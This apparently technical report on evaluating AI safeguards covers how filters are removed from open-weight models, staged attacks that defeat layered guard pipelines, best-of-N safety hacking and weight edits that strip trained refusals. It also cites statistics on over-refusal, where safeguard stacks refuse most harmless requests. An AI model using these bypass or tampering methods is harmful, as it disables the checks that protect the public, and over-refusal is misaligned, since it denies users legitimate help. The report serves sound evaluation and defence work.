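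Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that the licences for the company's most capable open models require filters, while the 4-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 klein use Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no such condition. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* tells users to add content filtering themselves. Alibaba's Qwen-Image is also Apache-licensed. Its model card (Qwen, 2025) doesn't mention a safety filter, and NVIDIA makes users responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model.

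Cosmos is closer to the 2022 approach, since version 1.0 ships with its four-part guard package. The licence notice in NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Predict1* also has a clause about users who bypass or disable a safety guardrail. This clause gives a company with lawyers a reason to keep the package, but it doesn't change the skill or time needed to remove it.

These few releases suggest that evaluators can't assume a downloaded image model has a filter. They aren't a survey, though, and newer releases need their own inventories, including FLUX 3 Image Klein, which Black Forest Labs already lists among its open weights. Black Forest Labs now puts much of its safety effort into the weights, by filtering training data and fine-tuning the model to suppress certain concepts. It reports that its fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and that standard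 moderation during deployment can eliminate most or all of the rest. Only people whose deployer runs that moderation benefit from it.

### False alarms give honest people a reason to remove a filter

Boykis got a black image when she tried to make a picture of dolphins for a blog post. A user in the fast.ai thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker* asked for a toy cat flying a plane, and the filter flagged one of the results as sexual content, so the user disabled the filter to see the picture. In an interview with CVPR Daily, a newsletter for a computer vision conference, researchers said the prompt "Asian woman" might unexpectedly lead to a blocked image.

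Another user, Ventura, reports in *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images* that every prompt produced a black image, including the tutorial's example of an astronaut on a horse. Ventura concluded that the filter was too aggressive and removed it. The same discussion mentions a fault on certain graphics cards that spoils generated images, so the filter's judgement may not have been the problem, though that makes little difference to a deployer who just wants a picture.

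Schramowski (2023) also left the filter out of a study in *Safe Latent Diffusion* because the filter had a high false-positive rate. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman".

Most of these reports are anecdotes. People post about a filter when it annoys them, so we can't tell from their posts how often it makes mistakes or how many deployers remove it as a result. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) gives a rough upper bound on the false-alarm rate for one kind of prompt. It used dictionary definitions as prompts to generate ten images for each of 26,204 nouns, and the filter blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 images, or 1.76%. Some of these were clearly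 mistakes, such as images for "System Clock", but the filter also blocked images for sexual terms, so the false-alarm rate was below 1.76%.

Even a low rate can annoy someone who generates hundreds of images. In the anecdotes, the toy-cat user and Ventura both had harmless requests, and both removed the whole filter instead of adjusting it. There was also little to replace it with. *DiffGuard* (2024) describes the Diffusers filter as the only open-source option made specifically for this type of image model, although deployers could adapt more general detectors. Removing the whole filter also removes protection against the content it was good at catching.

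Some hosting companies let developers turn off the safety filter for this reason. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the company keeps a filter on for people who use certain image models through its website, but lets developers who connect their own software disable it, because the filter can be too restrictive or flag safe content. Stability AI also acknowledges that the filter on its hosted service produces false positives.

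### Scores for four kinds of component

The scores for the system prompt, guard model and decoding constraint assume a deployer who has the weights. The scores for the provider-run filter assume a customer of a hosted service that offers no way to turn the filter off. All the scores are estimates based on how each component works and on the cases above, and a tester should replace them with measurements of the actual system. The completeness scores assume that no other part overlaps with the one being scored.

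| Measure | System prompt | Separate guard model | Decoding constraint | Provider-run filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (0–4) | 1, or 0 if the deployer has to write the prompt | 0 if opt-in, 1 if on by default | 1 if the code has a setting for it, otherwise 2 | 4 |
| Time | About 1 minute | 0 to 10 minutes | 1 minute to a few hours | Unknown, since it takes a break-in |
| Money | $0 | Below $0, because removal frees memory and computing power | $0 | Unknown, since it takes a break-in |
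| Completeness | 100% of what the text prevented | 100% of what the guard blocked | 100% of what the rule blocked | 0% without a break-in |
| Loss of useful function | About 0 points, or more if the prompt also described the task | 0 points or below, as false alarms stop | 0 points or below | Not applicable |
| Detectability (0–2) | 0 in private, 1 on a public service | 0 in private, 1 on a public service | 0 in private, 1 on a public service | 2 |
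| Reuse (0–2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The decoding constraint has the widest range because it depends most on how the developer wrote the code. A close equivalent in image generation is the method in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which steers each image away from unwanted concepts as it forms, without retraining the model. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents a setting in the Diffusers library that turns this steering off, so the method scores 1 for skill. A developer could instead spread a constraint throughout the generation code so that removing it takes hours of debugging. That would slow down the first person to try, but its reuse score of 2 means that everyone after that could download the edited code.

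Only the provider-run filter does well on every measure. On the API for one of Black Forest Labs' hosted models, for example, an outside company supplies the filters for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and according to NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, developers can't adjust or remove them. Developers can adjust the filters for some other categories, such as gore, so a single provider's filters may need separate scores. At Replicate, using the off switch takes a skill level of 1 and about a minute. If a provider also publishes the weights of the model it hosts, the last column covers only people who stay on the hosted service, and the skill level is 0 for anyone who downloads the model.

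Removal also costs less than tampering, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier work that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large language model from Meta, for under $200 in computing costs. Someone determined to misuse a model of that kind could afford both removal and tampering, so differences of a few minutes or dollars in the first three columns do little to predict what that person will do. These differences matter more for deployers like the toy-cat user, who might have left the filter alone if removing it had taken all afternoon.

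## Measuring how well the wrapper works while it is in place

Two rates describe how well a wrapper works while it is in place. The block rate is the share of harmful requests that the wrapper stops, counting only those that would succeed without it. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the wrapper stops.

Many studies instead report recall, the share of all harmful examples that a filter flags, including those that would have failed even without the filter. Recall can differ greatly from the block rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a probe on Llama 2, an older Meta model. The probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, and almost the same prompts produced harmful answers with the probe as without it.

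### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and would succeed without a filter. The filter catches 80% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 blocks are right, or about 7%. Harmless requests are so much more common that a 1% false-alarm rate on them produces far more blocks than an 80% success rate on the harmful ones. Even if the filter stopped all 100 harmful requests, only about 9% of its blocks would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still stopping 80 harmful requests would raise the figure to 44%.

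The harm from wrongly blocking a request depends on what happens after the block. If the service bans the account behind every blocked request, and each request comes from a different person, it bans about 12 harmless customers for each harmful one. Passing the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does for biology on Fable 5, does less harm. For someone who runs a filtered model at home, most of the blocks will be mistakes, which is why some Stable Diffusion users stopped using its filter.

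A false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless requests the tester used. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same setting, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark that pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. Ordinary traffic probably contains few harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, but a service for nurses or security researchers could get many.

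### Why testers have to adapt to the wrapper

Developers often test filters on published lists of harmful prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new and the rest from public collections. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

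Qwen3Guard's score may have dropped partly because its training data included the public prompts or others much like them. The new prompts were probably harder too, since many presented a harmful request as research or business. The 57-point gap may therefore combine two effects, and 145 prompts is a small sample. Still, the 91% figure is a poor guide to how well the filter would work against people who write their own prompts.

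Real attackers also change their approach when something fails. In adaptive testing, the tester knows which wrapper is running and searches for requests that get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one kind of search isn't enough. A filter that looks for improbable text stopped every prompt that ended in a computer-generated string, but none of 100 fluently written attacks. With a guard model in place, 3% of attacks succeeded when the search recombined stock sentences, and 19% succeeded when a second language model rewrote the requests, even though the rewriting search tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates.

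An output filter also leaves the model's underlying capability intact, so a user may still reach it by sampling repeatedly (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026, *No More, No Less*). If a filter stops 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, so the true figure is probably lower. Even so, a block rate means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts each attacker got.

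The scoring can also go wrong. Testers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments this grader returned a refusal instead of a verdict on 240 of 8,003 answers. Another grader classified 167 of those 240 as harmful. Counting the missing verdicts as failed attacks would have understated the success rate of the fluent attacks by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. When none of 300 attacks got past their full set of safeguards on Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported that they had found no successful attack within their search budget, which is a weaker claim than a 100% block rate.

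### Attacking a pipeline one layer at a time

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several layers hold up when an attacker targets each one separately. One classifier checked requests to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and another checked its answers. Both classifiers were copies of Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, prompted with instructions and a few examples. The researchers set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries. They consider this rate too high for most real services, so the test favoured the defender.

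A standard attack that rewords requests to make them more persuasive succeeded on none of a set of unambiguously harmful requests, even with 40 attempts at each. The researchers then built a staged attack, which finds a way past each component of the pipeline in turn and combines the results, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests. A version developed against a substitute pipeline succeeded on 33%, although the researchers chose the most promising variants by checking them against the real pipeline's components.

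The 0% result was therefore evidence about only one attack. Measuring how often each classifier fails alone wouldn't have shown whether one request could defeat them all. Testing that requires an attack designed for the whole pipeline. The layers did provide some protection, since the staged attack succeeded less often than the standard attack did on the unprotected model.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which layer blocked a request, because that information lets an attacker work on one layer at a time. They also advise developers not to publish their guard models or close relatives of them. This advice is hard to follow for people who deploy open-weight models, since they often rely on guard models that anyone can download. An attacker can then practise on an exact copy of the filter without sending the deployer any requests.

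### How current guard models compare

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 texts covering eight kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and self-harm. The table gives results for seven of the models. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were unsafe.

| Guard model | Parameters | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
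| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% |

Across all 14 models, size had almost no correlation with recall. This helps people who have little memory for running a model, although the ranking depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

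Qwen Guard came first because of one such choice. It labels texts safe, unsafe or controversial, and the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have cut recall to 46.8% and put the model in tenth place, while raising precision to 89.1%. A deployer can choose either rule, and these figures imply that the model flagged about 46% of the safe texts under the first and about 7% under the second.

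The precision figures don't carry over to ordinary traffic, because 54.7% of the test texts were unsafe. The safe texts all came from one collection, which the researchers sorted using automated toxicity scores. They also left out material on weapons, terrorism and cybercrime, so we can learn little from the ranking about the misuse that worries governments most.

The low score for gpt-oss-safeguard needs context too, because the model applies whatever policy its user supplies, and its score depends partly on that policy. It caught only 8.6% of the texts in the profanity category, but a deployer who is worried about bomb-making may not want it to flag swearing.

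Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reports a comparison that the benchmarking company ran in partnership with NVIDIA. NVIDIA makes several of the models involved, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, with exceptions for harmless mentions of sensitive topics, and ran every guard on the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Its headline measure is F1, which combines precision and recall:

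F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is convenient for ranking models on one dataset, but it changes with the share of harmful examples. The filter in the 100,000-request example would score 0.88 on a test where half the requests were harmful, but 0.14 on the service's actual traffic. The largest of the three datasets consists of real users' prompts, about 7% of them toxic. That share is closer to ordinary use than an even split, but it is still 70 times the share in the example.

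Artificial Analysis therefore also shows recall next to specificity, the share of safe content that a guard allows (100% minus the false-alarm rate). It concludes that no single guard is best. A clinical tool might accept many more false alarms to avoid one miss than a consumer chat service would. The time each guard adds to a request also matters and may rule out the most accurate guards.

Both comparisons scored only requests, so they don't measure how well a guard catches a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. They also don't cover agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *SafePro* (2026) tested guards on unsafe instructions to agents doing professional work. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 50.5% of them and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard detected 10.9%, the reverse of their order in the table. In *StepGuard* (2026), which used records of agents' actions, the same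 Qwen guard averaged an F1 of 19.1 out of 100, compared with 84.4 for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose hosted model. An evaluator should look for results on the kind of traffic the deployer expects, and run a new test if there aren't any.

### Filtering each token as the model writes

Unlike a guard model, which judges text that already exists, a decoding constraint affects what the model writes next. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) presents a constraint that limits how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway.

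The method relies on a value estimate. At each step, the value V is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far, if the model carries on as usual. The deployer picks a threshold c, and the generation code allows a token only if adding it would leave V at or above c. The allowed tokens keep their relative probabilities:

new probability = old probability ÷ total probability of all allowed tokens

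Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the tokens have values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the code rules out the second token. The first token's probability then rises to 71% and the third's to 29%. Several earlier methods instead raise or lower every token's probability according to its value, so they can alter an answer even when nothing in it is risky.

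In practice, the code draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model and accepts the first one that passes. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest value, so a token below the threshold can still get through.

An intervention is needless if the filter rules out a token in an answer that would have ended up safe. Let p be the share of answers to a prompt that are safe without the filter. For a single prompt, the bound is

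share of safe answers that the filter alters ≤ c ÷ (1 − c) × (1 − p) ÷ p

Einbinder and colleagues prove a version of the formula averaged over prompts, but counting answers to one prompt shows where it comes from. Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers, 900 of them safe, and the threshold is 0.5. When an answer's value first falls below 0.5, its chance of ending up safe is less than half. Unsafe answers should therefore outnumber safe ones among those that fall below the threshold, and only 100 answers are unsafe. So the filter alters at most about 100 of the 900 safe answers, or 11%. With a threshold of 0.2, at most about one in five of the answers that fall below it should end up safe, so the filter alters at most about 25 safe answers, or 2.8%.

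This argument requires the true value, which nobody knows. Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate it from the model's internal activations, and the estimate can be wrong. To restore the guarantee, they run the filter on a set of answers already known to be safe and choose a threshold that keeps needless interventions below a target rate. The guarantee then holds for new prompts that resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. It limits only needless interventions, not how many harmful answers get through.

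In one set of experiments, the share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5% on one collection of prompts, from 76% to 93.5% on a second and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. The target rates for needless interventions in those runs were 45%, 85% and 65%, so the filter could alter a large share of the safe answers. An altered answer isn't a refusal and may differ by only a few words. The same 8-billion-parameter model supplied the safety labels for training the filter and graded the results, and the main experiments didn't include attackers who adapt to the filter. The results show that the method works on ordinary prompts, but that it intervenes more often than the word "selective" might suggest.

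### Picking the best of many filtered answers

Some systems generate several answers to each request, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the remaining answer that scores highest on a reward model, a separate model that estimates how good an answer is. This procedure is called best-of-N, where N is the number of answers generated. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that how well the filter works can depend on N.

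If the filter lets a few unsafe answers through and the reward model gives some of them very high scores, a larger N makes it more likely that one of them will be selected, even though the filter's accuracy stays the same. Suppose 1% of the answers a model generates are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The chance of generating at least one of these, and so returning an unsafe answer, is 1% when N is 1, 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) when N is 100, and over 99% when N is 500.

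The researchers simulated a less extreme case. On average, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model usually scored unsafe answers lower, but its errors on them varied more, so it occasionally rated one far too highly. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the answers that passed kept the share near 2.3%.

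The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%. Both reward models chose from the same filtered answers, so the difference came entirely from how they ranked them.

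Limiting how strongly the system favours high scores can keep the problem from growing with N, but it doesn't remove the unsafe answers that the filter has let through. With the second reward model, this limit gave a worse result than plain best-of-N, 8.7% against 6.8%. A filter's error rate on single answers is therefore not enough for a deployer who uses best-of-N. The tester has to run the filter with the same reward model and number of answers as the deployer.

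### Why stacked wrappers are hard to predict

Adding a second filter helps most when it catches what the first one misses. If two filters check the same text and let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' failures. Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their failures were uncorrelated. If ρ were 0.5, they would together miss 12%.

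Real stacks are harder to predict because the layers run in sequence and some change the next one's input. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small older model: two text filters, two probes, a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that garbles several copies of the request and takes a vote on the answers. They tested each safeguard alone, then attacked the whole stack. They also tested the stack without the guard model, which stopped so much that it hid the other layers' effects.

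For the six layers without the guard, the separate tests predicted that 47% of attacks would succeed, but 57% did. This was still better than the 65% for the strongest of the six alone, though the improvement was less than half the predicted size. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than its stronger member alone.

With the guard model included, the stack let through 2% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on harmless prompts was much clearer. The guard alone left 26 of 100 unanswered, while the full stack refused 83, which was 23 more than expected from the separate tests. No safeguard had refused those 23 when tested alone. They were probably refused because the system prompt and the voting method both alter how the model generates its answer, and together they produce refusals that neither causes by itself.

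Newer models and better-designed stacks may behave differently, but high refusal rates have also been found elsewhere. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studied ways to defend image-processing models against attacks that disguise requests. Combining two published defences gave the study's best safety result, but the system then refused 84.0% of the harmless requests used to test for over-refusal, above the study's 35% limit for a usable system. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found other drawbacks, including worse performance on ordinary tasks and higher computing costs. Simple rule-based defences preserved a model's reasoning far better than some sophisticated ones that make the model reflect on its answers.

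A developer reporting a block rate for a stack of layers should measure it on the full stack, and report the false-alarm rate from the same configuration. If a deployer finds that the full stack refuses most harmless requests, they will probably drop some layers, and neither figure will then apply to the layers that remain.

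## Measuring what the model does without the wrapper

Anyone who leaves out the wrapper is running the stripped model. Its response to a harmful request depends mostly on its trained refusals, which tampering can also undo. An evaluator therefore needs to test the model with and without its trained refusals, each time with the wrapper on and off.

### A test with four cells

Suppose a developer runs the same harmful requests through all four set-ups and records harmful compliance, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. The numbers here are invented:

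| | With the wrapper | Without the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 6% | 30% |
| Tampered weights | 18% | 90% |

The wrapper blocks 80% of harmful answers in both rows, stopping 24 of every 30 from the original model and 72 of every 90 from the tampered one. A developer who tested only the original model inside its wrapper could truthfully advertise the system as "94% safe". That figure falls to 70% for someone who runs the model without the wrapper, and to 10% if they also remove the model's refusals.

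The 6% applies to customers of a deployer who keeps the filter, the 30% to users of a careless deployer who doesn't, and the 90% to people who download a re-published "uncensored" copy. The tampered model is also worth testing with the wrapper on. Someone who tampers with a model to do harm has no reason to install a filter, but a business can accidentally damage a model's refusals when it fine-tunes the model for its own purposes, and it may well keep the filter. A hosting company might also offer an uncensored model behind a filter.

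The example also shows that no single number describes how much of a system's safety comes from its wrapper. Per 100 requests, the wrapper prevents 24 harmful answers with the refusals in place and 72 without them. The refusals prevent 12 with the wrapper running and 60 without it.

The block rate will probably differ between the rows. A tampered model answers requests that the original refuses, and many of these may be blatant ones that a filter catches easily, which would raise the tampered model's block rate. So the tester should measure all four cells instead of calculating the fourth from the other three. All four need the same requests, number of attempts per request and grader. The tester should also report how much effort went into the tampering and whether the tampered model still performs well on ordinary tasks.

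### The safety gap

Compliance shows whether a model answers, not whether the answer is any use. A small model might comply with every request and get most of the facts wrong. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, deals with this by combining two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous-knowledge questions × compliance rate

The safety gap is this score after someone removes the model's safeguards, minus the score before.

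The accuracy figure comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even when the model would otherwise refuse. The compliance figure comes from 1,111 openly dangerous questions, with a grading model classifying each response as compliant or not. Grading those responses for accuracy would be more direct, but publishing a set of correct answers would be hazardous.

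The table applies the formula to the toolkit's biology results. In most rows, the "after" figures come from editing the weights directly, without training. The researchers couldn't make the edit work on the largest Llama model or the smallest Qwen model, so those two rows (marked with an asterisk) use versions fine-tuned on 51 harmful examples. Some gaps look off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
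|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 66% | 3% → 85% | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% → 82% | 39% → 100% | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B* | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
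| Qwen2.5 0.5B* | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The edit changed accuracy by at most two points, so the models' safety training had left the knowledge in place and only made them less likely to output it.

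The toolkit's developers conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. That fits the Qwen family up to 32 billion parameters, but among the Llama models the gap grows up to 8 billion and then narrows at 70 billion, because both 70-billion-parameter models already complied with a fair share of dangerous requests. A model with a small gap can still be unsafe. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of only 0.10, but it complied with 75% of the biology requests before any modification. Developers should report the "after" score next to the gap, because it measures how compliant the model would be once a determined user had modified it. The lower "after" score for Llama 405B doesn't mean that it is safer than the 70-billion-parameter models, which scored 0.64 and 0.66 when the researchers fine-tuned them on the same 51 examples.

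The toolkit also covers accidental damage from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 examples that contained only safe responses, many of them refusals. The model's compliance with dangerous biology requests still rose from 0% to 74%. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data could lose most of its refusals without noticing, particularly if a filter hides the change.

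The tampering method also affects how useful the model remains. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the harmful examples lowered the quality of its answers to ordinary trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while the direct edit left it at 92%. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might wrongly conclude that refusals can't be removed without making the model much less useful.

The score is a rough proxy. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random and never refused would score 0.25, so the 0.23 for the smallest Qwen model isn't evidence of dangerous knowledge. If models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place, the score is too high. Both families date from 2024, and their results can't replace a test of the model under evaluation. The toolkit leaves out filters, so it covers only the two cells without the wrapper, and a developer would have to add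 the other two.

### Trained refusals can go as well

A developer might argue that although a filter is easy to remove, the model's refusals will still protect people. Researchers tested this in three studies in 2026, which included models trained to keep refusing after tampering.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, ran the broadest of the studies, *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Seven were deliberate attacks and two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, as long as the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

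All 21 models had at least one tampered version that scored above 0.74. The score measures the average harmfulness of the answers, not the share of requests answered. The limit on lost ability makes the result more convincing. Without it, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on the general test from 59% to 18%, and a model that impaired would comply with harmful requests but give little help with them.

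Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The team itself also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

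The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as among the most popular open-weight models, but none had more than 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable ones have. In a few extra runs, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, which suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model. Some models had little protection even before tampering. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before it and 0.90 after.

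These attacks mostly involved training, which takes some computing power and data. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether methods that need less of either would work. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with its ordinary refusals, with TAR, and with SEAM, a defence meant to make a model's general abilities collapse if someone fine-tunes it for harm. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on three benchmarks, before and after a direct edit to the weights.

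| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% or 68% | 29% → 33% or 77% |

SEAM gave little protection because it was designed to resist fine-tuning, and the edit involves none. TAR did better, but Kuo and colleagues report conflicting figures for it on both AdvBench and HarmBench. The two HarmBench figures are too far apart to rely on either without rerunning the test.

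The researchers counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 differently edited copies of the model answered it. This measure fits a determined attacker who can keep many copies, but someone who downloads an uncensored model usually gets one. When the researchers used a separate sample of requests to pick the most promising copy of the SEAM model, that copy answered 84% of AdvBench but 8% of HarmBench. With five copies, the figures were 95% and 90%. Testers should therefore report how many tampered copies they used, just as they would report the number of attempts in a bypass test.

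*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also tested two kinds of attack that need no training. One kind changed the models' internal states. The other worked only through the text given to the model, so it is closer to a jailbreak than to tampering. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructing safeguard, and SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into the earliest stage of training. Harmful responses rose substantially under both kinds of attack. Someone who has the original weights can therefore raise the 30% in the four-cell test's example without tampering, so the tester should include jailbreaks in both rows.

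Refusals still help when nobody tries to remove them, for example when a careless deployer drops the filter but changes nothing else. All three studies mainly concern safeguards that stop a model from outputting what it has learned, rather than efforts to keep dangerous material out of the training data.

### How durability tests mislead

Developers of tamper-resistant models usually publish tests in which the safeguards survive. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the tests for two defences, TAR and RepNoise, and found that small choices by the tester could make a weak safeguard look strong. TAR's developers had reported that it blocked access to knowledge relevant to biological weapons through up to 5,000 steps of hostile training. RepNoise's developers had reported that Llama 2 7B, protected by their defence, still refused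 over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

One problem was that the reported results depended partly on luck. The RepNoise code fed in the training examples in a fixed order, so the attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the three training speeds tested, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. The original TAR paper reported that the model scored at most about 45% on the biology questions after each of three attacks, and at chance level (25%) after two of them. When each attack was run five more times, the best run exceeded 60% for all three, close to the undefended model's score.

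Repeated attempts matter when testing the model without the wrapper, as they do in bypass tests, because a defence that holds in one run may fail in the next.

The software and settings also affected how reliably attacks worked. Attacks were more consistent when Qi and colleagues used a popular training library instead of the original papers' custom code. An attack on TAR that sometimes failed worked reliably after one modest change of settings. A developer can't test every combination of software and settings, so a handful of failed attacks is weak evidence that no attack would work.

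An early version of TAR still had dangerous knowledge that one test format missed, even before anyone attacked the model. It scored at chance level when the tester presented the questions as plain text and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or people read the full answers. A revised version fixed this problem but handled harmless biology questions badly, which a test of dangerous questions alone would miss.

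Both defences were supposed to remove harmful information from the model, but training on data without any of that information brought it back. For RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. If harmless training restores a dangerous ability, evaluators can conclude that the safeguard hid the ability instead of removing it.

An average across attacks can hide the most effective one. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and put the average result in their main table. Twenty of the 28 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, which the developers had found largely broke the safeguard. An attacker would use one of those two, so the worst result is more informative than the average.

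Qi and colleagues compare a good durability claim to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know how much protection they are getting, even though the rating doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe. A claim about a model should likewise specify the attacker, the tools and the amount of effort.

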